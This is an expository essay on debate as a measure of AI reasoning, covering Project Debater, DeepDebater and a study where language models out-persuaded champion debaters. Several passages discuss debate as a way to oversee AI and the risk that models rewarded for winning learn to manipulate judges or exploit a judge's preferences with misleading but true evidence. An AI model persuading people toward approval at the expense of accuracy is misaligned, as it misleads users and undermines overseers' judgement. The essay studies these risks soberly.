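# Debate as a Test of AI Reasoning: Evidence, Persuasion and Judges

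## What a debate demands and how it is scored

In a debate, two sides argue for and against a proposition, called the motion, and a judge (a person, audience or model) decides between them. Courts and parliaments work partly this way, and students debate competitively, with fixed speaking times and experienced judges. Debate interests artificial intelligence researchers for two reasons. Arguing a case draws on many abilities at once, so a machine that argues well has demonstrated a range of abilities. And a person who can't check a machine's answer may still be able to follow two machines arguing over whether it is right. Both uses depend on what winning proves, because a debater (a person or model that argues for one side) can win by changing minds or by leading the judge to the correct answer, which are different achievements.

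### One motion from start to finish

The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) says that debaters learn the motion 15 minutes before they speak and may prepare only with their one teammate, without the internet. Each speaker then has seven minutes. Opponents may interrupt with a question or comment of up to 15 seconds, and a speaker should accept at least one.

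A debater supporting the motion "We should subsidize preschool" needs facts from scattered sources, such as a news story about parents returning to work, a table of reading scores or a line in a city budget. Most of what has been published about preschool is useless to her. Noam Slonim, who co-led the development of IBM's debating machine Project Debater, told Amer in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that a usable piece of text has to be relevant to the topic, argue something about it and support the right side. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) also separates claims from evidence. A claim is a concise statement with a clear stance on the motion, such as "preschool gives poor children a better start". Evidence is a sentence that gives some indication of whether a claim is true, such as a report that children from one programme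 were more likely to finish school.

Telling which side a fact supports is harder than it sounds, because the answer depends on the reasoning a debater attaches to it. Suppose preschool fees have risen twice as fast as wages. A supporter of preschool subsidies will say that families can no longer afford the fees. Her opponent can use the same figure to argue that a subsidy would have to keep growing as fees rose, and that providers would end up with the money.

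She also has to turn her facts into a case by explaining who would receive the money, why it would have the effect she promises, and why that effect matters enough for the state to pay for it. Proving only that preschool raises reading scores isn't enough to carry the motion.

Then the opponent says that most of the subsidy will go to families who already pay for preschool themselves. He is objecting to waste and hasn't denied that preschool works, so more evidence about reading scores wouldn't answer him. She might reply that the subsidy should depend on income. But if her teammate has already promised free preschool for everyone, that reply would contradict the promise, and judges at the championships treat contradictions within a side as a fault.

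Finally, debaters have to consider the judge. An audience of economists will want to hear about costs per child, while parents may want to know what will change immediately. Wording also matters. The championships' manual gives the example of a phrase about deprivation among "lower decile groups", which conveys much less to a listener than a plain statement that a policy will push very poor people into life-threatening poverty.

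People manage most of these skills separately without much trouble, but combining them under time pressure is harder, since a fact assigned to the wrong side during preparation later helps the opponent. In 2021, Slonim and colleagues rated debating as much harder for language technology than translation or summarization, partly because it requires so many of these skills at once.

### Why argument counts as a sign of reasoning

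In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed an argumentative theory of reasoning. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments. On the traditional view, it exists to help a person think better alone, and argument is one of its uses.

According to the theory, listeners gain from what others tell them but risk being misled, so they check what they hear against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. A speaker they don't trust enough can still persuade them by offering premises they already accept and showing that, given those premises, rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should be good at judging other people's arguments, should look mostly for support when they produce their own, and should reason best when they have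 somebody to argue with.

Groups have done much better than individuals on the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". With E, K, 4 and 7 showing, the right choice is E and 7. Only about 10% of people working alone find it, but in groups the figure reached 80%. Mercier and Sperber point to transcripts in which most participants gave way only after somebody had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong, rather than simply deferring to someone who knew the answer. If one person in ten can solve the task alone, a random group of five contains a solver about 41% of the time ($1-0.9^5$), so groups that reach 80% must be doing more than copying a member who already had the answer.

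This result holds for problems with an answer that one person can demonstrate to another. Groups have a mixed record on other kinds of task, and when all members agree from the start, discussion tends to strengthen their shared opinion, whether or not it is correct.

The philosopher Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, points to a weakness in the theory. Mercier and Sperber count it in their favour that they can explain confirmation bias, the strong tendency to find reasons for what one already believes. Dogramaci asks why a speaker would benefit from making others believe what he happens to believe, true or false. The ability to manipulate listeners would be useful, but that would mean making them believe whatever suits him, whether or not he believes it himself. If speaker and listener have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to be wrong, so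 spreading his view gains him nothing on average. If he knows that he has better evidence, he can simply share it. If he has no idea whose evidence is better, pushing his view will do as much harm as good.

Mercier replied that both parties may do best to assume at first that they are right, and then let listeners sort the true from the false. He and Sperber give an example of how this could save work. Two engineers, one favouring a suspension bridge and the other a cantilever, each build the case for one design, so each has to find only half as many arguments. Dogramaci grants that they may have a point about bridges but doubts that it generalizes, because the reasons bearing on most everyday choices aren't hard to find, and when people do miss them, their bias toward their own side is usually to blame.

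The objection weakens the evolutionary explanation more than the experimental results. Groups do solve the card problem, whatever the origin of the bias. A formal debate doesn't need natural bias either, because the organizers create the engineers' division of labour by assigning the sides. But the objection does show that one-sided advocacy works as a search for truth only if the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one.

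There is a second reason to be cautious about treating a good speech as a sign of good reasoning. On Dogramaci's interpretation, the theory is about "advertised" reasons, which are considerations that people present as good reasons, whether or not they are good and whether or not they caused the belief. A debater who drew her side by lot is an extreme case. Her speech is good evidence that she can find and present reasons, but it is no evidence of how she would reach a conclusion of her own.

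More recent work connects argument and reasoning inside language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, examined the working that such models write out before they answer, using 8,262 problems. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, had been rewarded in training for correct answers reached through long working. After allowing for length, the share of traces in which it posed and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher than for a comparable model without that training, and the share in which it shifted perspective was about 21 points higher. Another language model labelled the traces, and its labels agreed substantially, though not perfectly, with a human rater's. In a separate experiment, small models developed more of this back-and-forth when they were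 rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting. These findings support a link between argument and good reasoning, but they provide little evidence about contests, because a model that argues with itself has no opponent trying to win.

### Moving an audience and finding the answer

Student competitions score persuasion, but judges follow rules about what should persuade them. At the World Universities Debating Championships, judges imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who is open-minded and well informed about public affairs but has no specialist knowledge. They set aside their own opinions and give little credit to mere appeals to emotion or authority. Good style can't make up for a lack of reasons. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) use nearly the same test. Under their judging guidance, the winner is the team that did most to persuade the judges by reasoned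 argument. Nobody in either competition looks up the right answer afterwards, and for a motion like the preschool one, which depends partly on values, there may be no agreed answer.

Public debates often use a cruder measure, in which the audience votes before and after the debate and the side that gains more votes wins. This measures persuasive effect, meaning how far a speech or conversation moves an audience's stated view, whether or not the new view is true. Slonim and colleagues acknowledge its defects. A side that begins with 80% of the room can gain at most 20 percentage points, while its opponent can gain 80, and personal opinion affects the votes in ways that nobody can fully control. At Project Debater's events, the organizers also asked which side had better enriched the audience's knowledge, which is a useful extra question, though a listener can feel enriched by something false.

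Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer, called the ground truth, so it can be measured only on questions that have such an answer. An invented example shows how far the two scores can differ.

A town argues about whether its preschool programme overspent last year. The auditors know that it didn't. Before a debate at a town meeting, 60 of the 100 residents there vote correctly that it didn't, and 40 vote that it did. The debater for overspending holds up a genuine invoice for a new roof, far larger than the money left in the account. His opponent talks movingly about how well the children read. Nobody mentions that the invoice was due the following year and belongs to that year's budget. In the second vote, 70 residents say that the programme overspent.

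Measured by persuasive effect, the winning side did very well, shifting the vote by 30 points. But if each resident counts as a judge, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, and nobody had to lie, since the invoice was real. Judges of student debates might well have chosen the same winner, because they rely on the material presented to them unless it plainly contradicts common knowledge, and the date on a roofing invoice isn't common knowledge. If the opponent had read out the date and the second vote had matched the first at 60 to 40, neither side would have shifted the vote, but accuracy would have been 60%, twice what it was in the actual debate.

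### The vocabulary of the experiments

Researchers care most about how accurately judges decide questions that no human can answer reliably, but nobody can score the verdicts on those questions. They therefore create an artificial knowledge gap, using questions whose answers they know and a weak judge who does not have those answers. A weak judge is less capable or less informed than the debaters, such as a small language model judging two larger ones, or a person judging a debate outside her own field. The researchers then check whether the debate makes the judge's verdicts more accurate.

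One convenient way to make a judge weak is to hold a hidden-information debate, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Julian Michael, who has run such experiments, described the common version in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, defend rival answers to a question about it, and can show the judge certified quotations. With two possible answers, a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

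A judge's score in a debate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In direct answering, the judge answers without hearing any arguments, so the difference between the two scores shows what the arguments contributed. This baseline is easy to beat when the judge can't see the story and mostly has to guess, but much harder to beat when she can see the whole problem.

In consultancy a single model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. In the version that Michael described, the consultant has an even chance of having to defend the correct answer or the wrong one. If the judge accepts the consultant's answer in a share $a$ of the cases where it is correct, and in a share $b$ of the cases where it is wrong, then

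$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}.$$

If the judge believes a consultant 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the consultant is very persuasive, but the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%. If she believes it 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, her accuracy rises to 70%. Her accuracy depends only on the gap between $a$, how often she believes the consultant when it is right, and $b$, how often she believes it when it is wrong. A debate is worth using if adding an opponent widens that gap.

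Consultancy also stands in for the way developers commonly train language models. In training by human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In training by AI feedback, another model does the rating, often following written instructions. Both methods teach a model to give answers the rater approves of, which match the correct answers only as far as the rater can tell what is correct.

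Two lines of research grew out of this. One tests whether audiences find a machine as good or as persuasive as human debaters. The other uses debate to supervise models, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, and there a persuasive debater is valuable only if the judge is right more often. An audience member at *Empirical Progress on Debate* asked Michael whether rewarding models for winning would also teach them to manipulate. He called this a common worry and said that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation, with the judge enforcing some rules of good faith. At the town meeting, an opponent would have had to check the date on the invoice.

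## Project Debater: building a case from 400 million articles

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to have it debate a champion on stage. The company's earlier machines had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Project Debater made its public debut on 11 February 2019 against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world debating championships. When Slonim and colleagues started, no language model could write a competent speech on request, so they split debating into small tasks and built a component for each.

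### From a motion to a speech

In June 2018, Project Debater argued before a small audience for the motion "We should increase the use of telemedicine" (medical care at a distance). The IBM team's tutorial, *Advances in Debating Technologies* (Slonim, 2021), uses the same motion in many of its worked examples, which makes it a good example for explaining how the system works.

Much of the work happens before a motion is announced. The team took about 400 million newspaper and journal articles from the LexisNexis archive and split them into about 10 billion sentences. For each sentence, an index records the words, the people and places named, and the Wikipedia concepts its phrases refer to. The Wikipedia links let a search for one phrase also find others with the same meaning, such as "physical discipline" for "physical punishment". IBM's own tool linked the whole collection in 40 hours by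 using the redirects that Wikipedia's editors had set up between alternative names. An existing tool would have needed 22 days.

Once the motion arrives, the system searches the index for sentences worded like arguments, a task known as argument mining. One search pattern is a word such as "study" or "research", followed by "that", the topic, and a word with a good or bad connotation, in that order. An invented example that would fit is "Researchers found that telemedicine improved recovery after surgery."

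Many sentences that fit a pattern are not arguments. Slonim gives the example of the motion that blood donation should be mandatory. A study's finding that blood donors have an 88% lower risk of heart attack and stroke is a reason to donate, but a blood bank's report that students give about 80% of its blood has no bearing on whether donation should be compulsory. To separate such cases, the team trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. People labelled the sentences that the network currently ranked highest, the team retrained it on their answers, and the cycle repeated. Labelling sentences at random would have been wasteful, because hardly any newspaper sentence is evidence for a given motion. The process produced about 200,000 labelled sentences, a third of which were arguments.

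Another model has learned to reorder the evidence by how convincing people are likely to find it. In one of the tutorial's examples, it ranked a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI would create jobs above a Chinese poll in which 53% of people expected it to. That ranking is sensible, since the newspaper is a reputable source and 53% is a weak majority. But no component in the system checks whether a sentence is true.

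The system must also decide which side each sentence supports, which researchers call stance classification. The team's early method broke this into three judgements, each with a value of $+1$ or $-1$. Let $m$ be the motion's attitude to its subject, $c$ the claim's attitude to its own subject, and $r$ the relation between the two subjects ($+1$ if they go together, $-1$ if they are rivals). Then

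$$\text{stance} = m \times c \times r,$$

where $+1$ means that the claim supports the motion. Take the claim "The alternatives to telemedicine are more expensive". The motion favours telemedicine, so $m=+1$. The claim is negative about its subject, so $c=-1$. That subject is a rival of telemedicine, so $r=-1$. The product is $+1$, and the sentence goes into the speech although its tone is negative.

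The version that debated in 2019 kept this logic but looked for the motion's subject inside each sentence and used rules to catch phrases such as "alternatives to". It accepted a sentence as evidence only if a neural network and a separate dictionary-based program agreed on the attitude expressed. Further rules handled reported findings. If a sentence said that a study found no evidence that violent games caused aggression, the system analysed only the part about games causing aggression, then reversed the result because of "no evidence".

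When this version classified 90% of the material, it was right about 95% of claims and 91% of evidence drawn from studies. That accuracy is good for a single sentence, but errors accumulate over a speech. If ten pieces of study evidence each have a 91% chance of being on the right side, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 39% ($0.91^{10}$). A stricter confidence threshold would reduce the errors but leave less material for the speech. One such error occurred at the Cambridge Union in 2019, where, as Fortune (2019) reported, the machine used an argument about bias in support of AI.

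The system also looks for related topics to widen its search. Arguments about some of these topics support the same stance, as when a debate on gender inequality takes in the gender pay gap. Arguments about others support the opposite stance, as when an argument for a multi-party system counts against the two-party system. The system finds candidates partly from phrases of the form "X versus Y", and it can make bad mistakes. Slonim lists one speech that offered global cooling as a welcome alternative to global warming and another that recommended homicide as an alternative to suicide.

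Mining finds only what somebody has written about telemedicine specifically. A human debater would also make general points, such as that people always worry about new technologies and later depend on them. IBM therefore built an argument knowledge base of texts that people wrote or edited in advance, grouped into about 50 recurring themes such as technology, the environment and black markets. Telemedicine matches the technology theme, which includes an opening where the machine calls itself "a true believer in the power of technology". The knowledge base also holds jokes, quotations and closing words.

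This approach works because the same arguments recur across debates. The team checked 184 speeches by experienced debaters who didn't know about the themes, and 87% contained at least one of the stored claims, usually in other words. Choosing the theme is harder than matching keywords, though. People often argue that a ban will create a black market, but Slonim pointed out to Amer that nobody expects internet cookies to be sold on street corners, so the argument doesn't fit a ban on them.

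### Answering an opponent by prediction

The system also prepares its rebuttal before the opponent speaks. It compiles claims he might make, using mined arguments for his side, the knowledge base and, for a few motions, an online debate guide. It stores each claim with a way of restating it and a reply. One predicted claim about telemedicine is that care will get worse, and the stored reply is that comparative studies found no link between telemedicine and patients' prognosis. Another is that doctors and patients find telemedicine unpleasant, and the reply is a mined quotation from a hospital's head of mental health, who says that patients, families and staff have had a positive experience.

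Speech recognition then turns the opponent's speech into text, a neural network adds punctuation, and other components compare the sentences with the predicted claims. Exact matches are rare. In one recorded speech on adding fluoride to drinking water, the speaker made the claim that fluoridation is safe and effective without using those words. She said that there were no proven side effects and that tests had found a net benefit to health.

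This design can answer only claims it has predicted, so it has no stored reply if an opponent raises a new point or joins two familiar points in a new way. It also treats a speech as a set of separate claims, although the way the claims fit together may be the most damaging part.

Finally, the system drops sentences that are too long, too doubtful or redundant, and groups the rest by theme. In a debate on banning trans fats, a sentence about damaged sperm belongs with one about infertility in women, though the wording differs. Each group becomes a paragraph, introduced by a Wikipedia concept that appears unusually often in it. The team wrote 62 rephrasing routines to make the result sound like speech, including one that inserts a job title when a quoted expert is unfamiliar. A fixed template then sets the order: greeting, definition, general arguments, a preview of the themes, the themed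 paragraphs, a challenge to the opponent and a closing. The developers also scripted a remark for any paragraph about poverty, in which the machine says that it can't experience poverty itself and has no complaints about its own standard of living.

### The debut and its vote

About 800 people watched the debut in San Francisco, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. Project Debater argued for the motion "We should subsidize preschool". Neither side knew the motion until 15 minutes beforehand. The developers had never used it in training, but they had picked it from their test motions because they expected it to produce a meaningful debate. BBC's *IBM's machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans* reported that IBM had a list of about 100 topics for the 2018 events that suited the machine's stored data. The debut therefore shows how the system performed on a promising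 topic, and is weaker evidence of how it would perform on one drawn at random.

Each side gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute summary. CNN (2019) reported that the machine cited a range of studies and argued that subsidized preschool could help break the cycle of poverty. Natarajan replied that subsidies would use up money that families could spend on other things, that some children would still be priced out, and that a government can't fund every worthwhile programme. According to CNN, the machine's second speech was well phrased but mostly continued its opening, and its best replies came only in the summary. TechTarget also found that the machine largely failed to address limited budgets, though Natarajan raised the point several times. MPR News (2019) quoted the machine asking whether opponents would "prefer poor people on their doorsteps". That question would be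 effective against an opponent who didn't care about the poor, but Natarajan was arguing about how best to spend the money.

Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported the motion and 13% opposed it. Afterwards, 62% supported it and 30% opposed it. Natarajan gained 17 percentage points and won.

The lopsided starting vote left Project Debater only 21% of the room to win over, against 87% for Natarajan. It also helped him because ordinary changes of mind favour the side with fewer supporters. If a quarter of each camp had changed sides and the undecided had stayed where they were, the motion would have lost 19.75 points of support and gained 3.25, ending at 62.5% for and 29.5% against, which is almost exactly what happened. The totals are therefore compatible with two debaters who were equally good at converting each other's supporters, but also with nobody leaving Natarajan's side. To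 tell these apart, one would need to know how each person voted both times.

The machine did better on the organizers' other question. VentureBeat (2019) reported that more than half of the audience said the machine had enriched their knowledge, while about 20% said the same of Natarajan. Slonim told Amer that the machine had scored higher on this question in almost all its debates with people. The audience therefore moved away from the machine's position even though it felt it had learned more from the machine. A system that can recite studies from 400 million articles should do well on this question, but the preschool vote suggests that this may matter little if the listener's real doubt is about the budget.

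The 2018 events had gone better. The machine won over nine people in the telemedicine debate and nearly tied in a debate on subsidizing space exploration. But the audiences were small, and the space speech was obviously pieced together. The Irish Times reported that the machine made the same economic point several times in slightly different words and said "voiceover" in the middle of a sentence, evidently because it had copied the passage from a video transcript.

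### Seventy-eight motions

Three public debates can't show how good a system usually is, so Slonim and colleagues also tested Project Debater on 78 motions. They began with opening speeches because they knew of no other system that could take part in a whole debate. Fifteen crowd workers read each speech without knowing its origin and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for the topic.

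The system competed with six alternatives. One was a program that summarizes documents, and another was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that the team had trained further on debate speeches. The other four joined separate arguments together, some from machines and some that people had written or checked. Project Debater scored significantly higher than all six. One of the six used arguments that Project Debater's own mining component had found, after people had removed the invalid ones and those on the wrong side. Since that alternative had cleaner evidence, Project Debater's advantage over it probably came from the framing, the general arguments and the arrangement. Human experts scored higher than Project Debater by a small but statistically significant margin.

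In a second test, twenty workers per motion read an opening speech by the machine, an opposing speech by a human expert and a further speech by the machine, and rated whether the first speaker was giving a "decent performance". The average was above the neutral score of 3 on all but three of the 78 motions, and at least 4 on 50 of them (64%).

A "decent performance" is a modest standard, and no human debater took the machine's place for comparison. The only comparisons were with deliberately poor substitutes, such as a second speech on a different motion. The human expert had recorded the opposing speech in reply to another person's opening, so it didn't attack the case that the machine had just made. A debater could therefore do well in this test without defending its own argument under attack, which the system had to do against Natarajan.

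The researchers had used the same 78 motions for years to track progress, and might gradually have tuned the system to them. They also tested it on 36 new motions and found little sign of this.

Mined arguments made up 41.8% of the words in the machine's speeches on the 78 motions. The knowledge base supplied 27.0%, stock phrases 17.6%, rebuttals 11.3% and restatements of the opponent's claims 2.4%. Slonim and colleagues emphasize that stock phrases account for less than 18%, but people on the project also wrote or edited the texts in the knowledge base, and the two together make up 44.6% of the output. Most of the rest came from journalists and the people they quoted. The machine was mainly choosing and arranging human sentences, which is a real part of debating but falls short of composing an argument.

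Almost every Project Debater speech had local faults, such as a sentence on the wrong side or one that made no sense outside its original article. The worst speeches had the same fault throughout. For the motion "We should increase the use of artificial insemination", the system used arguments about breeding livestock. These were relevant to the words of the motion, but any person would have known that the debate was about human beings. For "We should not subsidize athletes", it offered several arguments about the harm that sport does to athletes' health and only partly addressed whether the state should pay them.

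Weak speeches were also short. On the 36 fresh motions, the low-scoring group averaged 793 words over three speeches and the high-scoring group 1,496. The system used only sentences that passed several strict tests, and few did on topics that newspapers seldom covered. The archive also limited the quality of the speeches. Slonim cites a passage claiming that global warming would spread the "malaria virus", although a parasite causes malaria, and another that repeated a sarcastic remark about university "scientists" as if it were a serious finding.

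### Why debate differs from chess

Slonim and colleagues concluded from this work that chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* lie in AI's "comfort zone" and that debate lies outside it, for four reasons. Games have a clear winner. Each move is well defined, and a program can often calculate its value. A program may win by tactics that no human understands. Developers also had huge amounts of structured data for many of the challenges, such as records of complete games. Slonim and colleagues also presumed that no single model trained end to end could handle debate.

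That presumption is the easiest part to test because some of the same researchers, including Slonim, returned to it in *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025). They reused 631 of the speeches that crowd workers had rated for Project Debater and measured how well 23 language models agreed with the human ratings. They then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write 600-word opening speeches on 76 of the old topics. It was given only a short instruction, with no article archive, knowledge base or template. Five model judges, chosen because they had agreed best with people, all rated its speeches above those of the human experts.

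No people rated the new speeches, so this isn't proof that an audience would agree. Model judges are known to favour polished style, and GPT-4.1 wrote neat paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, whereas the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. But the judges don't simply favour machines, since one strong model judge gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points less than people had given them. The test also covered only opening speeches, while a 2026 contest set elite debaters against language models in text conversation. Still, a single model now does much of what Project Debater needed dozens of components to do, and the presumption about end-to-end systems no longer holds.

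Lack of data was the reason most closely tied to the technology of the time. IBM's researchers had to hire debaters to record speeches and pay people to label hundreds of thousands of sentences, because each component had to learn its task from examples of that task. Large language models learn from text in general, including written arguments, so they don't need a collection of debates to write a good speech. Sternlicht and colleagues note that such collections are still either small or short on detailed quality ratings.

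The argument about moves has two parts. The first is that debate has too many possible moves, and too complicated a position, for a program to search through them as it would in chess. That was true, but it became less important once a model could produce a plausible reply directly, without listing the alternatives. The second is that a move in debate has no objective value, which better technology doesn't change. A chess position is won, lost or drawn with best play, even if nobody can work out which, whereas the value of a fact about cost per child depends on whether the judge is an economist or a parent.

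The lack of an objective winner is a similar problem. Without a score, a program can't improve by playing millions of games against itself and learning from the results. In 2019 this kind of training was impractical because each verdict required human raters. A language model can now give verdicts cheaply, so developers have a score to train on. But unlike checkmate, a verdict on preschool subsidies depends on the judge, and a program trained on such verdicts learns to persuade that particular judge. This problem will remain for motions about values, but not for questions with a ground truth against which researchers can check the verdict.

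A debater also may not have to use tactics that people can follow. Slonim and colleagues considered it implausible that a debater could win with a strategy that the audience judging the debate didn't understand. But listeners who understand a speech's sentences can be persuaded without knowing why those sentences work on them. IBM's own project is an example. Its researchers had trained a model of persuasiveness on more than 30,000 statements that people had rated, and Slonim then told Fortune that the team hoped to "reverse-engineer" the model to find out why people found some arguments more persuasive than others. The machine could thus select for a quality that its developers couldn't yet explain. The need to be understood comes from having a human audience rather than from the technology, and it restricts the wording of a speech much more than the strategy behind it. It needn't apply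 at all when the judge is a model.

### DeepDebater and its twenty rounds

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system that takes on the parts of debate that Project Debater had simplified. It conducts American policy debate, a school and college format with two teams, eight speeches and periods of cross-examination. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan and the negative team attacks it. Both teams rely on "cards", which are long quotations from published sources with the key words highlighted, accompanied by a full citation and a one-line summary called a tag.

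DeepDebater draws on more than 3 million cards that students and their coaches used in real tournaments. It divides the work among groups of agents, each a copy of the small language model GPT-4.1-mini with different instructions. One agent drafts an argument, others search for cards and choose among them, and a reviewer criticizes the draft until it approves the result or the allotted rounds run out.

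The format determines what the agents must find. To claim an advantage for a preschool subsidy, for example, a team would need separate cards showing that parents are leaving work now, that the subsidy would cut fees, that lower fees bring parents back to work, and that this matters, perhaps because it keeps families out of poverty. Other agents prepare the negative side. They may argue that the plan falls outside the motion, that it would cause a new harm, that a different plan would be better, or that its philosophy is wrong.

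For each later speech, the agents receive the entire transcript so far. Project Debater could recognize only the objections on its list, but a model with the full transcript can at least attempt a reply to a point that nobody predicted, such as Natarajan's about the budget. The agents also work from cards instead of newspaper sentences written for other purposes. Each card has a tag explaining what an earlier debater used it to prove, so students have already made many of the decisions about what counts as evidence and for which side.

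To test the arguments, Roush and colleagues gave five experienced debate coaches three advantages by DeepDebater and three by people, all on the same topic and without the authors' names. The coaches rated them from 1 to 5:

| Average coach rating | DeepDebater | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (strategy and persuasiveness) | 4.32 | 3.65 |
| Factuality (accuracy of the claims) | 4.45 | 3.98 |
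| Faithfulness (how well tags match their cards) | 4.81 | 4.05 |

These are encouraging scores from people who know the format well, and the coaches usefully considered accuracy separately from persuasiveness. But three arguments are very few. Adding more coaches, or repeating the ratings three times as the researchers did, gives a better estimate of what coaches think of those arguments, but little information about the next one the system will write. The human examples were also drawn at random from the tournament collection, so they represent ordinary competitors more than champions, and DeepDebater could search the same collection while writing its own arguments.

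The researchers then ran 20 simulated debates, each with DeepDebater facing a human-written opening case. It won nine of ten on the negative side and eight of ten on the affirmative, or 85% overall. Gemini, a Google language model, judged the debates by reading the transcripts.

Even with a perfect judge, 17 wins in 20 rounds would leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard 95% confidence interval for the win rate (Wilson's method) runs from about 64% to 95%. The system would probably win more often than it lost against cases like these, but 20 rounds are too few to distinguish a moderate advantage from near-total dominance. The opposition was also limited because a written opening can't be adapted to exploit a weakness in the opponent's reply, which is much of what a good human team does in the later speeches.

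The choice of judge is a more serious problem. If Gemini prefers dense, orderly, model-written text, running 2,000 rounds would only measure that preference more precisely. Roush and colleagues partly anticipated this by giving the same transcripts to two other models. The win rate was 80% with Claude as judge and 83% with GPT-4.1, though 20 rounds that each end in a win or a loss can't produce 83%. The three judges mostly agreed, but they may share the same preferences, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same family as the model that wrote DeepDebater's speeches. Nobody compared the verdicts with those of human judges on these rounds or with a ground truth, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how well the speeches persuade people or how accurate the judges are.

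Human judges had already assessed a language-model debater on a small scale. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) evaluated an earlier system using both a model-based evaluation and three experienced Chinese debate judges from outside computer science. The judges assessed each debate independently, and the majority vote decided the result.

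## Champion debaters against language models in text conversation

Five coaches and three model judges evaluated DeepDebater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, which measured the opinions of the listeners themselves. The researchers, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that studies advanced AI), Stanford and the London School of Economics, compared language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the models were more persuasive than every group of them.

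Each persuader exchanged private messages with one person, nobody argued the other side, and no audience voted. The results therefore measure persuasive effect in conversation, and the debaters could not use one of their main skills, rebutting an opponent's case.

### Five groups of human persuaders

Each participant first rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. A web platform then paired them at random with a person or a model, without telling them which, and the two took turns writing. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about something non-political. The researchers counted only the shift beyond the control group's as persuasion, because answering the same question twice might itself change people's ratings.

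The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. They recruited three groups of skilled people to compete against the models. To pick the best amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The second group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the researchers let them vote on which positions to argue. The third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

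The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000. The tournament winners and the debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI's. This bonus averaged between £8 and £10.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
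| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid research, 7 hours' practice (running totals) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 4.6-point lead over the debaters is pooled from three experiments, while the 4.1-point lead comes from the second experiment alone. The debaters trailed by 6.0 points in the first experiment, so the gap narrowed by 1.9 points after coaching, not by the 0.5-point difference between the pooled lead and the second experiment's lead.

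Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 returning debaters in two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Some of the narrowing of the AI's lead must therefore come from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

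The best of 318 individual human scores, a coached debater's 9.9 points, was also 4 points below the AI's average. This comparison is limited because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and the statistical method pulls such noisy scores towards the group's average. When the researchers removed that adjustment, three scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

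Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI had an advantage in length and speed. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The platform also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the models wait about 92 seconds and write only about 55 words, and those models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

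Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the amount of text an AI produces matters because it carries factual claims. They used an automated system to extract every checkable claim and fact-check it by searching the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Under the constraint, participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, almost twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

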